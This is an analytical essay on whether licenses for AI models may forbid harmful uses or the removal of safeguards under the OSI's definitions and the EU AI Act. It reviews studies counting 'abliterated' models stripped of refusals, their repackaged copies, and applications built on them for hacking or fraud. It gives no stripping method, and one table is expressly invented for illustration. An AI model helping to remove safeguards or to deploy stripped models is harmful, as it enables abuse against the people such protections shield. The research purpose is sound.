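Under the definition of open source that most programmers accept, a publisher can require forks to change their name but cannot forbid harmful uses or the removal of a safeguard. That definition comes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that approves licenses meeting its ten criteria. The OSI tried to register "open source" as a trademark in the 1990s and failed, so it can only object when a company uses the term differently. Its approval still matters because many companies let their programmers use software under approved licenses without consulting a lawyer. The European Union's AI Act also relaxes some duties for open source models, although it uses its own test.

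### Applying the definition to each condition

Clause 4 of the Open Source Definition lets a license require modified versions to carry a different name or version number. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (Open Source Initiative, 2006) explains that users have a right to know who is responsible for their software and that authors have a right to protect their reputations. The drafters allowed restrictions on modified versions reluctantly, and an early text of the definition, in a copy kept by the Linux Documentation Project, calls the clause "a compromise".

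Clause 4 doesn't mention rules like Meta's, which require a fork to keep the original's name. The OSI has approved the Common Public Attribution License, which requires on-screen credit, so a credit requirement doesn't always disqualify a license. But Moonshot's display rule for Kimi applies only to large businesses, which seems to conflict with clause 5's ban on discriminating against persons or groups.

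A compatibility test is acceptable if a fork that fails it loses only the name. If the license forbids people to distribute a fork until it passes, it breaks clause 3 of the Open Source Definition, which requires a license to allow modified versions and their distribution on the original terms. It probably also breaks clause 7, under which everyone who receives the software gets the same rights without needing a further license. Sun's Industry Standards Source License, which the OSI approved, avoided this problem by offering a choice. A modified version had to follow the relevant standard, or its maintainer had to publish the differences and a free reference implementation. An AI publisher could similarly allow people to distribute a fork that fails a safety test, as long as its maintainer publishes the results.

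A ban on harmful uses, even criminal ones, breaks clause 6, which forbids restricting anyone from using the program in a particular field. A ban aimed at armies or police forces also breaks clause 5. According to the Open Source Initiative's note on clause 5, a license may warn people about export laws but may not incorporate them. By the same logic, using an open source program for fraud is a crime but does not breach the license.

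A license term that forbids removing safeguards conflicts with clause 3 of the Open Source Definition, which requires licenses to allow modification. If the term allows people to run a model only with its original filter, it may also break clause 8, which protects people who extract a program from its original package.

The OSI does accept some limits on the freedom to modify, including requirements to keep or provide a function that a maintainer might prefer to drop. Version 2 of the GPL requires some modified programs to display a copyright notice when they start. The AGPL requires a modified program that people use over a network to offer them its source code. The Cryptographic Autonomy License, which the OSI approved in 2020, requires anyone running the software for other people to let them retrieve their own data. Bruce Perens, who had drafted the Open Source Definition, left the OSI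 during the dispute over that license.

A defender of a safeguard clause could argue that a permission prompt deserves the same treatment, since it also protects the user. The likely reply is that the approved conditions give people information, code or data, while a compulsory prompt controls how the program works for someone who may not want it. A hidden mark identifying the model that made an image is closer to the approved conditions, because it resembles a copyright notice. But a license that required every fork to keep the mark would go further than the three licenses the OSI approved.

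Clause 4 also allows a condition that might suit AI models. A license may forbid distributing modified source code if it lets people distribute the original together with "patch files", which contain only the changes. An adapter is much like a patch file, so a publisher could ask people who change a model to distribute the original weights and a separate adapter. Users could then see what someone had added and run the original without it. The comparison is imperfect because clause 4 also requires permission to distribute the finished program, and a model has no clear division between source code and finished program. An adapter can also remove refusals, so this rule would make the change visible without preventing it.

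### LaTeX and the limits of a renaming rule

A dispute over LaTeX shows how a renaming rule can come close to a ban on modification. LaTeX, which many scientists use to write their papers, is a large collection of files that extends Knuth's TeX. A document loads the files it needs by name, so if it specifies the class "article", LaTeX looks for a file called article.cls. LaTeX's developers wanted a document to look the same on every computer, so the LaTeX Project Public License required anyone who distributed a changed file to rename it.

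In 2002, Debian's developers objected to LaTeX's requirement that modified files be renamed. A browser works just as well under the name Iceweasel, but a renamed article.cls stops doing its job because existing documents still load the old file. Someone who fixed a bug in it would have to edit those documents, or change the other files that load it and then rename those files too. The Open Source Definition grew out of Debian's guidelines, which contain the same clause on names. The objectors read that clause as covering the name people know a program by, not the names that other software depends on. LaTeX's developers answered that a silent change to a standard file could alter papers whose authors had already checked them.

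The Free Software Foundation barely accepted the old license. TeX can substitute one file for another, so a maintainer could rename article.cls and documents would still load the new version. Without that feature, the foundation would have classed the license as nonfree.

The LaTeX developers eventually changed the rule. Version 1.3 of their license lets a modified file keep its name if it clearly identifies itself as modified wherever the original would have identified itself to the user. The maintainer must also describe the changes and either include the original or explain where to get it. Debian accepted this, and the OSI later approved version 1.3c.

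AI software has functional names too. An editor extension may look for a coding agent by its command name, and a company's software may request a model by a fixed identifier. If a renaming rule covered those names, a fork would not work with anything built for the original. The publisher could apply the rule only to the name people see, or follow LaTeX and let a fork keep its technical names if it announces that it is a modified version. A forked coding agent might then display a notice at startup that it no longer asks before running commands. Such a notice would be more informative than a new name alone, and a license requiring it would be fairly close to one the OSI has approved.

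### Llama, RAIL and the Open Source AI Definition

Meta called Llama 2 open source when it released the model in July 2023, and the OSI objected within days. The license required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, which the OSI considered discrimination against a group, and the use policy restricted fields of use. The OSI objected again in 2025, to later versions of Llama. Llama 4's policy also withholds rights in the model from people and companies based in the EU, which restricts by location rather than by use.

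The OSI wrote its original definition for programs, whose source code a programmer can read and edit. Reading a model's weights explains very little, so in October 2024 the OSI published a separate Open Source AI Definition. Under this definition, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The publisher must release the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Some free software advocates considered the definition too weak because it doesn't require publishers to release the training data itself. Meta disputed that open source AI has a single definition.

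Few well-known models meet the definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data information the definition requires. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves "open source" for models such as OLMo, whose publisher also releases training data and code.

When the OSI tested its new definition on existing models, it concluded that BLOOM would probably qualify if its legal terms changed. BigScience had been open enough about how it built the model, but the RAIL license's list of forbidden uses was an obstacle.

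The requirement to document training could help preserve safety properties, although the OSI did not adopt it for that reason. If the publisher has released its safety training code and described the data in enough detail, a hobbyist whose fine-tuning weakened a model's refusals can repeat the safety training, which a ban on certain uses would not help them do.

### Is unrestricted use neutral?

The OSI has made its case against use restrictions in several places, including its notes on the definition and its statements about AI. It rests on four premises:

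1. Open source software is valuable because anyone can use, combine and improve it without asking permission.
2. A list of forbidden uses makes people check each project against the list, and vague items leave them unsure of the answer.
3. Cautious people will then pay a lawyer or choose other software, while malicious people ignore the list.
4. Governments can forbid harmful uses directly, and have police and courts to enforce the ban.

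If all four are true, use restrictions burden legitimate users and prevent little harm. Licenses with such restrictions should then not share a label with licenses that lack them, because people could no longer rely on the label to know that they can proceed without asking permission.

The second premise is hard to dispute for wording such as BigScience's ban on disparaging others. The third is only partly right, because a license may deter a cautious company from harmful but legal uses. The fourth is the weakest. When Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, many countries had no specific law against fake intimate images of real people, so for a time the license forbade some harmful uses that the law did not.

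Defenders of behavioral-use licenses also argue that permitting every use is not neutral, because it favors people with the money and computers to exploit a model over those it harms. SIL International, an organization that works with minority languages, wrote a RAIL license so that it could release models of indigenous languages while guarding against uses that might hurt their speakers. The license went further than OpenRAIL by restricting commercial use. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, under a license meant to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. Without restrictions, a large company could take the recordings and sell speech software back to the people who made them.

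The Open Source Initiative's explanation of clause 6 lends this reply some support. The clause is mainly meant to stop licenses from excluding businesses: "We want commercial users to join our community, not feel excluded from it." The OSI plainly means to favor business, which is a good reason to reject SIL's limit on commercial use but a much weaker reason to reject a ban on harassment.

The OSI could concede that no license is neutral and still object to letting each publisher decide which uses are wrong. Meta's ban on military use, which exempts American security agencies, is defensible but hardly impartial. The OSI's argument seems stronger than its critics' here. The communities in the two language examples were deciding about their own recordings and languages, whereas the publisher of a general-purpose model sets rules for millions of strangers.

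The programmer DeVault (2022), in *Open Source is defined by the OSI's Open Source Definition*, avoids much of the dispute by accepting that publishers may prefer other terms and asking only that they market the result under another name, such as "source available". Mozilla had asked much the same of Debian over Firefox. A publisher who wants a safeguard clause can therefore adopt one and give up the "open source" label.

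### When one product inherits many lists

Clause 6 also has a practical benefit, because most software products combine work from many publishers. Debian distributes more than 60,000 packages. If one in a hundred had its own list of forbidden uses, a company selling computers with every package installed would have to read more than 600 lists.

Small license conditions have piled up before. The original license for Berkeley's version of Unix required any advertisement that mentioned the software's features to credit the university. Other developers copied the license and replaced the university's name with their own. The Free Software Foundation counted 75 such credits in a 1997 version of NetBSD, an operating system descended from Berkeley's. The university dropped the requirement in 1999. Credits like "Built with Llama" would pile up in the same way if many publishers required them and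 companies combined those publishers' models.

Bans on particular uses can usually be combined without conflict. If someone merges a model that may not give medical advice with one that the military may not use, both bans apply to the result, but people can still use it for everything else. Naming rules, however, can be impossible to satisfy together. If another publisher copied Meta's prefix rule and required its own name to come first, nobody could lawfully distribute a merger of its model with Llama.

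The AGPL creates another kind of conflict because it forbids further restrictions. A developer who copies code under a behavioral-use license into somebody else's AGPL program cannot satisfy both licenses when distributing the result. An agent program that only sends requests to a separate model probably avoids the problem, since the two remain separate works.

A standard list of forbidden uses would remove much of this burden, which was the hope behind the RAIL license generator. But publishers would have to give up clauses written for their own concerns, and the largest publishers have preferred to write their own terms.

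### What the label is worth under the EU AI Act

The AI Act makes providers of general-purpose AI models keep technical documentation for regulators, give documentation to companies that build on the model, and appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that providers of open source models are exempt from these three duties but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

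The exemption has a drawback for safety because the documentation it waives includes how the provider tested the model and what the tests found. A fork's maintainer could use this to check whether a change had weakened a safeguard.

To qualify, a license must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The guidelines list restrictions that disqualify a license:

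- limits to noncommercial or research use
- bans on distributing the model or its components
- restrictions that apply above a certain number of users
- requirements to get a separate commercial license for specific uses

Llama's threshold of 700 million users falls under the third item. A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for the model, even under a license that is free for academics but not for businesses.

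The Commission is more tolerant of restrictions based on safety. Paragraph 80 of the guidelines would allow no restrictions on use except requirements to give credit and share on similar terms. But paragraph 84 permits "specific, safety-oriented terms" for applications or domains where using the model would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The terms must be proportionate to the risk, rest on objective criteria, and not unfairly target particular groups. The guidelines don't reconcile the two paragraphs, but paragraph 84 is most naturally read as an exception to paragraph 80.

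A ban on developing biological weapons would almost certainly fit the exception. OpenRAIL-M is less certain to fit. Its ban on predicting who will commit a crime protects fundamental rights, but its ban on all medical advice also covers harmless answers about a cold. A provider who wanted the exemption would have a better chance with a license that prohibits only a short list of seriously dangerous uses.

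The guidelines give less support to a clause protecting safeguards than to a ban on certain uses. Paragraph 84 allows limits on where people use a model, but removing a refusal or filter is a modification, and paragraph 81 describes a right to alter the model without payment "or other restrictions". Read literally, the guidelines let a publisher forbid people to use a model for cyberattacks, but not forbid them to remove the refusals that help prevent such attacks. A publisher could argue that both kinds of term serve the same purpose.

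| License term | Open Source Definition | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| A fork must change its name | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| A fork must pass a test before distribution | Not allowed | Probably not allowed |
| No use in listed dangerous applications | Not allowed | Allowed if proportionate and objective |
| No commercial use | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Nobody may remove a safeguard | Not allowed | Probably not allowed |

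The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But the European Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a cautious provider has good reason to follow them.

The most powerful models can't use the exemption at all. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that it does not cover models with systemic risk, the category in which a frontier release is likely to land. The act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that figure is six operations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text, used in training. Amazon's Ergo, a large coding model that uses 55 billion parameters at a time, would cross the line at about:

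10^25 ÷ (6 × 55 billion) ≈ 30 trillion tokens

Some developers already train on that much text, so Amazon may have had little to gain from a license that met the Commission's conditions. The exemption is more likely to matter to Google, because its largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters and would need about 54 trillion training tokens to cross the threshold.

The label matters even less to most people who make forks. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the change takes a lot of computing relative to the original training, and it expects few modifications to qualify at present. Abliteration, which removes a model's refusals, takes very little computing, so someone who does it normally has none of these duties, whatever the license.

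### Gemma 4 and the licenses of late 2026

In April 2026 Google dropped its own terms for Gemma and released Gemma 4 under the Apache license. Google's announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), gives three reasons: autonomy, because developers can modify the models however they see fit; control, because they can run them privately on their own machines; and clarity, because they can build on them without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". The second reason has little to do with the change of license, because people could already run earlier Gemma models privately. The third is more persuasive, because people had made over 100,000 variants of Gemma, and the old terms required anyone who distributed one to pass on Google's restrictions.

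The Apache license lacks the old ban on circumventing safety filters, and the announcement doesn't discuss this. Someone who removes Gemma 4's refusals and keeps the required notices therefore complies with the license, while doing the same to Gemma 3 probably breaches Google's terms.

Other publishers have chosen permissive licenses, sometimes for business reasons. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the Apache license in August 2025. GeekWire explains that this put the models outside OpenAI's exclusive agreement with Microsoft, so any cloud provider could offer them. Meta chose the Apache license for Muse Glimmer, and NVIDIA dropped its guardrail clause from newer licenses.

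Several of the strongest open-weight models still have restrictions. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models as of December 3, and Ergo 177 days behind. Moonshot's license for the earlier Kimi K3 required larger hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement. Meta put commercial limits on Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, but not on the much smaller Muse Glimmer. IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) found that several companies offer both permissive and restricted models within one family. Publishers seem more willing to give up control of smaller models, while the restrictions on larger ones often protect income from hosting. Size isn't the only factor, however, since DeepSeek released its large R1 model under the MIT license.

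Amazon's license for Ergo combines commercial and safety terms. Amazon (2026) released the model on December 1, saying that customers wanted control over their AI, including the ability to run it on their own hardware and customize it with their own data. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German trade press article, people may modify, distribute and sell the model if they include the license with every copy. A company that hosts it for others needs a separate contract once the company and its affiliates reach $20 million in total revenue in 12 months. A use policy bans fraud and attacks on other people's systems, requires human oversight of important decisions in areas such as credit and medicine, and forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards.

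The hosting rule alone would keep Ergo from being open source under either the OSI's definition or the Commission's guidelines, so Amazon's safeguard clause did not change the model's status. Amazon calls the model "open-weights", the kind of honest label DeVault asked for. KIberblick reported that, despite the clause, versions with the safeguards bypassed were circulating on Hugging Face by the day after the release.

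## What has been measured about compliance and unsafe derivatives

The altered copies of Ergo involve one model and one license. Other researchers have examined hundreds of thousands of models, either to see whether license terms carry over when people reuse a model or to count the models that no longer refuse harmful requests. These are separate questions because a fork can keep its license terms and lose its refusals, or the reverse.

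### License terms in applications

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected the records of 1.6 million models in April 2025. They picked the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes and searched GitHub for Python programs that use them. Some programs only mention a model in a comment, so the researchers looked for commands that load it. They then compared each model's license with the licenses in the program's files.

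Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5 percent) broke the researchers' compatibility rules, nearly always because the model had restrictive terms and the application had a permissive license. In 85 percent of the violations, the model had an AI-specific license, such as a RAIL or Llama license, and the application had a permissive one. Applications kept the model's AI-specific license in only 0.4 percent of cases.

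The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on which license compatibility rules are used. When Jewitt and colleagues applied two other sets of rules to the same stage, they found violation rates of 1.1 and 3.2 percent. Those rules largely ignore AI-specific licenses, so they probably miss real conflicts. But the stricter rules may count too many violations. For example, a program can contain only a model's name and download the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs it. Its developer can put the program under the MIT license without changing the terms on the weights, and arguably hasn't distributed the model. The 35.5 percent figure is good evidence that people who read only an application's license often won't learn about the model's restrictions, but it doesn't measure how often infringement occurs.

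A follow-up paper, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains from a training dataset to a model to an application. Where all three had a declared license, AI-specific licenses survived the step from model to application 4.2 percent of the time. Permissive licenses survived the whole chain 95.1 percent of the time. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a license that restricts how it can be used, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a license did not carry StarCoder's license forward.

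The chains overlap heavily. They contain only 24,076 applications, so a popular model, or one trained on many datasets, counts many times. The sample also leaves out the roughly 93 percent of Hugging Face models whose publishers don't list their training data. Even so, both audits found that few applications carry AI-specific terms forward, which is a problem for publishers who rely on a flow-down clause to inform users.

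### License changes between models

Laufer and colleagues compared the license labels of parent models and their derivatives across 320,065 links and found that the derivative had a different license in 14.98 percent of cases. Most changes were from restrictive or commercial licenses to permissive ones or ones that require sharing on the same terms. Gemma's license, for example, changed most often to Apache or MIT, despite the flow-down clause in Google's terms. The researchers think developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement.

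The evidence for that direction is a little weaker than it appears, because the order used to measure it doesn't run consistently from strict to loose. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licenses in the order that best fitted the license changes, and 84 percent of the changes followed it. Gemma and Llama licenses come near the start and several open licenses near the end, but the MIT license comes before one of the RAIL licenses. A developer who moved from MIT to that RAIL license would therefore count as following the order while tightening the terms.

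The 85 percent rate is also a poor measure of compliance with the parent's license, because many parent models had permissive licenses and developers give up nothing by keeping a permissive label. A better measure would be the share of derivatives of restricted models that kept the restrictions, which the overall rate doesn't show. The data include only derivatives whose makers declared a parent, so the study probably misses some of the most deliberate violations, in which someone hides a model's origin to escape its license.

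Safety information can disappear along with the license. On average, a derivative's documentation page was about half as long as its parent's. About 30 percent of derivatives had pages whose wording suggests that software generated them, so some license labels may be a program's default rather than the uploader's choice.

### Missing license texts

Even permissive licenses generally require people to keep the license text and copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether models, datasets and applications labeled with the permissive licenses MIT, Apache or BSD contained both. They ran a license scanner on the files where such text usually appears and required a match of at least 90 percent with the full license.

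| Labeled with a permissive license | Number checked | Had license text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets on Hugging Face | 1,015 | 23 (2.3%) |
| Models on Hugging Face | 4,077 | 132 (3.2%) |
| Applications on GitHub | 16,408 | 12,172 (74.2%) |

Large organizations did no better, with both items present in only 7 of 462 models and datasets from the 15 most-followed verified organizations in the sample. A publisher who owns a model doesn't breach its own license by leaving out the text, but others then have no notice to preserve. Even when a model had both items, the application kept the model's notice in only 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links (5.75 percent).

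The gap between models and applications is probably due largely to how the two sites work. GitHub projects usually include a license file, while Hugging Face uploaders usually enter the license as a label on the model's page. Jewitt and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

A developer who drops an Apache notice, which is easy to keep, probably never thought about the license. Much of the loss of restrictive terms in the other two audits may likewise come from carelessness rather than defiance. Hugging Face could reduce carelessness by automatically copying the parent's license and use policy to each declared derivative. That would not stop someone who removes refusals on purpose, but the next person to build on the derivative would have a better chance of learning what the publisher had forbidden.

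### Telling maintainers about a conflict

There is some evidence that people correct license problems when told about them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, built a tool that looks for conflicting licenses in software that uses language models. They reported 60 conflicts to the affected projects. Developers had confirmed 11 and fixed 8 by the time the paper was written. Six of the confirmed conflicts involved AI-specific licenses.

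Eight out of 60 is only 13 percent, though some developers may have responded later. A request to restore a model's refusals would probably succeed less often, because correcting a license may take a few minutes, while restoring refusals takes work and removes the feature that the fork's users wanted.

Wang and colleagues also found at least one license conflict in 52 percent of the supply chains they studied. They defined conflict broadly enough to include differences between the MIT and Apache licenses, which most developers combine without concern. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often people ignore restrictions meant to prevent harm.

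### Two counts of models without refusals

10a Labs searched Hugging Face by keyword and went through the collections of 15 known producers, which together yielded 17,727 candidates. An AI model classified 3,471 of them as originals and 8,164 as repackaged copies, and rejected about 30 percent as irrelevant. No human checked its decisions. Because the search relied mainly on keywords, it would have missed a stripped model with an ordinary name.

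*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a method that depends less on names. If a model's parent and its training data both lack safeguards, the model probably lacks them too. The researchers mapped these relationships among 17,104 language models, trained a program on examples they had labeled, and identified 11,598 models as lacking safeguards. To check the results, they gave 55 harmful prompts to 84 of these models and to 22 that the program had classified as safe. The models identified as lacking safeguards answered without a recognizable refusal 69 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for those classified as safe.

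The two totals measure different things. Lin and colleagues included models that never had safety training, so not all of their 11,598 models had safeguards removed. The 10a Labs count covers only deliberate removal. In both studies, most of the uploads were compressed copies, which made up about 75 percent of the models in Lin and colleagues' 2025 study and 66 percent of the repositories that 10a Labs identified.

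### What one takedown removes

The 10a Labs figures give a rough idea of how much a publisher would achieve by getting an original taken down:

8,164 copies ÷ 3,471 originals ≈ 2.35 copies per original

On average, a safety-stripped model therefore has 2.35 copies in addition to the original. If Hugging Face removed every original at once, the 8,164 copies would remain, or about 70 percent of the uploads (2.35 of every 3.35). People could keep using them because each copy works on its own.

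Repackaging rates vary widely around the average. Other users had repackaged one producer's 192 originals about 1,800 times, or more than nine times each on average. Removing one of those originals would leave about 90 percent of that model's uploads, and these models are presumably among the most in demand.

Targeting the accounts that make copies would be more efficient, since three accounts made 52 percent of them. But one of the three mostly repackages ordinary models, so closing it would also remove many harmless files. Another disappeared from Hugging Face after the count, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs reports that other copies remain elsewhere. Anyone who has downloaded an original can also repackage it again.

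Other hosts limit what Hugging Face can achieve alone. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of their 11,598 models, or 33 percent, on at least one of five other hosting sites. A publisher would need to send a notice to each site, and a host in another country may give less weight to a use policy or safeguard clause.

Hugging Face had flagged only 1,916 of the 11,598 models, or 16.52 percent, as unsuitable for all audiences. The flag warns visitors but leaves the model available for download. According to the researchers, the site acted on user reports and did not search for such models itself. The rate reflects how Hugging Face applied its own content policy and does not measure how often publishers tried to enforce their licenses.

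### Applications that use these models

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that include, recommend or default to a safety-stripped model. It classed 411 of them, a quarter, as explicitly malicious because their stated purpose was hacking, fraud, writing malware or otherwise exploiting the lack of safeguards. The rest could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Most had attracted little attention, averaging about seven stars each.

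The estimate of a quarter is uncertain. In the 2025 study, two security professionals reviewed a smaller set of 229 such applications and classed only 14, or 6 percent, as built for malicious services. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling with explicit or offensive content, and none was for hacking or writing malware. The two studies used different search methods and definitions of malice, and the larger one again relied on an AI classifier that nobody had checked. Neither study measured how much harm the applications did.

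Lin and colleagues also found direct evidence of license violations. They investigated websites that advertised uncensored AI services and identified 98 open-weight models without safeguards that 52 of the sites used. The licenses for 25 of these models did not permit this commercial use, and 25 of the 52 sites used at least one of them.

This is better evidence of a breach than a mismatched label, because a site that charges its customers is plainly commercial. But the terms these sites broke restricted commercial use and did not address safety. The sites had also chosen to sell what other companies avoid, so they are a poor guide to how most businesses treat licenses. The study also can't show how many others chose a different model because of its license.

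### Did license terms change behavior?

Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen all have many safety-stripped derivatives. Llama and Gemma had restrictive license terms for most of the period that 10a Labs studied, while Qwen models were largely under permissive licenses. If restrictive licenses deterred people from removing refusals, models with such licenses should have fewer of these derivatives than similar models without them.

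In the published figures, Western models account for 57 percent of the safety-stripped repositories. Llama makes up 52 percent of those Western repositories, or about 30 percent of the total. The same calculation gives about 10 percent for Gemma and 30 percent for Qwen. Judging these shares requires knowing how many derivatives of any kind each family has. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked each family's share of new derivatives.

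| Family | Share of safety-stripped repositories, January 2024 to March 2026 | Share of new derivatives of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | About 30% | 11% in February 2026 |
| Gemma | About 10% | About 10% from May 2025 to March 2026 |
| Qwen | About 30% | 69% in February 2026 |

Dividing the first column by the second wouldn't show whether Llama's license encourages people to strip its refusals or Qwen's discourages them, because the columns measure different things. The first covers 26 months and includes repackaged copies, which Lambert and Brand left out. Llama's share of new derivatives also changed over time. It was 44 percent in August 2024, four times its share in February 2026, so Llama's 30 percent in the first column looks low compared with the earlier month and high compared with the later one.

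Producers published about 89 new safety-stripped models a month until late 2025, when new software made stripping models much easier. After that, they published about 338 a month. Neither Llama's nor Gemma's terms changed in those months, so a change in license can't explain the jump. Technical difficulty had evidently been holding many people back, which suggests that the licenses alone were not holding them back. 10a Labs thinks that producers choose Qwen mainly because it is widely used, not because it is Chinese, and it did not report that they considered licenses.

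Licenses may still influence people who publish under their own names. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, withheld modified Gemma 2 models because of Google's terms, even though others had already published their own versions. This is real compliance, but it does little to reduce supply when anonymous uploaders aren't worried about the terms.

Restrictive terms don't seem to have driven ordinary users away either. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models without use restrictions were losing their share of Hugging Face downloads, mostly to models with acceptable use policies. Chae and colleagues found such policies on about a fifth of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. Download counts don't show whether people accepted the terms or wanted the models and ignored the terms.

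### A fair test with Gemma 3 and Gemma 4

Comparing Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 is a better test of license terms than comparing Llama with Qwen, because Google changed the license for Gemma 4 while the publisher and general design stayed the same. A researcher could take every original derivative from the first six months after each release and measure what share had lost its refusals. If Google's old terms deterred people from removing refusals, the share should be higher for Gemma 4.

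The researcher would have to test how the derivatives respond to harmful requests rather than rely on their names. An uploader who fears Google's terms might strip the safeguards from a Gemma 3 model and give it an innocent title, then openly advertise a Gemma 4 model as stripped. A keyword search would register an increase in stripped models when only the advertising had changed. It would also help if the people judging the responses did not know which license applied.

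A simple before-and-after comparison of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 would still be misleading, because removing refusals became easier between their releases in March 2025 and April 2026. The models also differ in their safety training. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes major safety improvements over earlier versions and few unjustified refusals. Stronger refusals might give people more reason to remove them, but having fewer unjustified refusals might give them less.

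A second model family can help separate the effect of the license from the effect of easier tools. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 and Qwen3.5 in February 2026, before and after the same technical change, and used permissive licenses for both. *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) lists two Qwen3.5 models and a Gemma 4 model under the Apache license. The invented figures below show how the comparison would work.

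| Family | Stripped share, earlier release | Stripped share, later release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, license loosened | 4% | 10% | +6 points |
| Qwen, license still permissive | 5% | 9% | +4 points |

Without Qwen, all six points would look like the effect of Google's new license. Qwen's share rose by four points with no such change, so the estimate for the license is:

6 − 4 = 2 percentage points

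This assumes that Gemma would otherwise have changed as much as Qwen, which one pair of models can't establish. The researcher could repeat the calculation with other families and with models of the same size. The researcher could also separate companies and named researchers from anonymous accounts, because a license might deter only the first group, and a single average wouldn't show that.

Studies of ordinary software offer a partial template. Kechagia et al. (2026), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects*, treated license changes as natural experiments. They compared each project's first year under its original license with its first year under the new one, adjusting for the project's programming language, its age and the new license's popularity at the time. An advantage of this design is that the project stays the same, whereas Google changed the license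 and the model together.

The closest equivalent in AI would be a publisher that changes the license on weights it has already released. NVIDIA appears to have done this with Nemotron 3 Super by switching it to a license without a guardrail clause. A researcher could compare the share of stripped derivatives before and after the switch. However, a single model may have too few derivatives for a clear answer, and interest in it would fade with age regardless of the license.

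In a stronger experiment, Hugging Face could show a random half of uploaders a short reminder of the parent model's license terms, then test how often the models published by each group refuse harmful requests. Random assignment would keep differences in popularity, tools and safety training from biasing the comparison. The result would show whether reminding people of a license changes what they do, which matters to a publisher who can't afford to sue. It would not show what the license achieves among people who already know its terms.

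### The gap for agent software

None of these studies measured forks of agent software that lost a sandbox or permission prompt. The 1,643 applications that 10a Labs counted use safety-stripped models. Some may be agents, but the study did not compare them with an original program or check whether they prompt for permission before acting.

The closest evidence concerns ordinary code. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (2026) analyzed about 570,000 projects and found that a project's license was associated with how likely other people were to copy its code. The association varied by programming language. Public domain terms, for instance, were linked to less copying in JavaScript and Ruby but had no notable link to copying in other languages. The study doesn't show whether licenses caused these differences, and it doesn't cover which parts of the code people kept.

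Agent forks would be easier to study than models in some ways. Zhu and colleagues have shown how to identify forks that have their own users and development, and GitHub records maintainers' changes. A researcher could see whether maintainers deleted a permission prompt, changed its default setting or never merged a later fix. Installing each fork and asking it to delete a file would show whether the prompt still works. With enough forks, the researcher could compare those whose license or trademark policy mentions safeguards with those that have no such terms, although few agent projects may have them yet.
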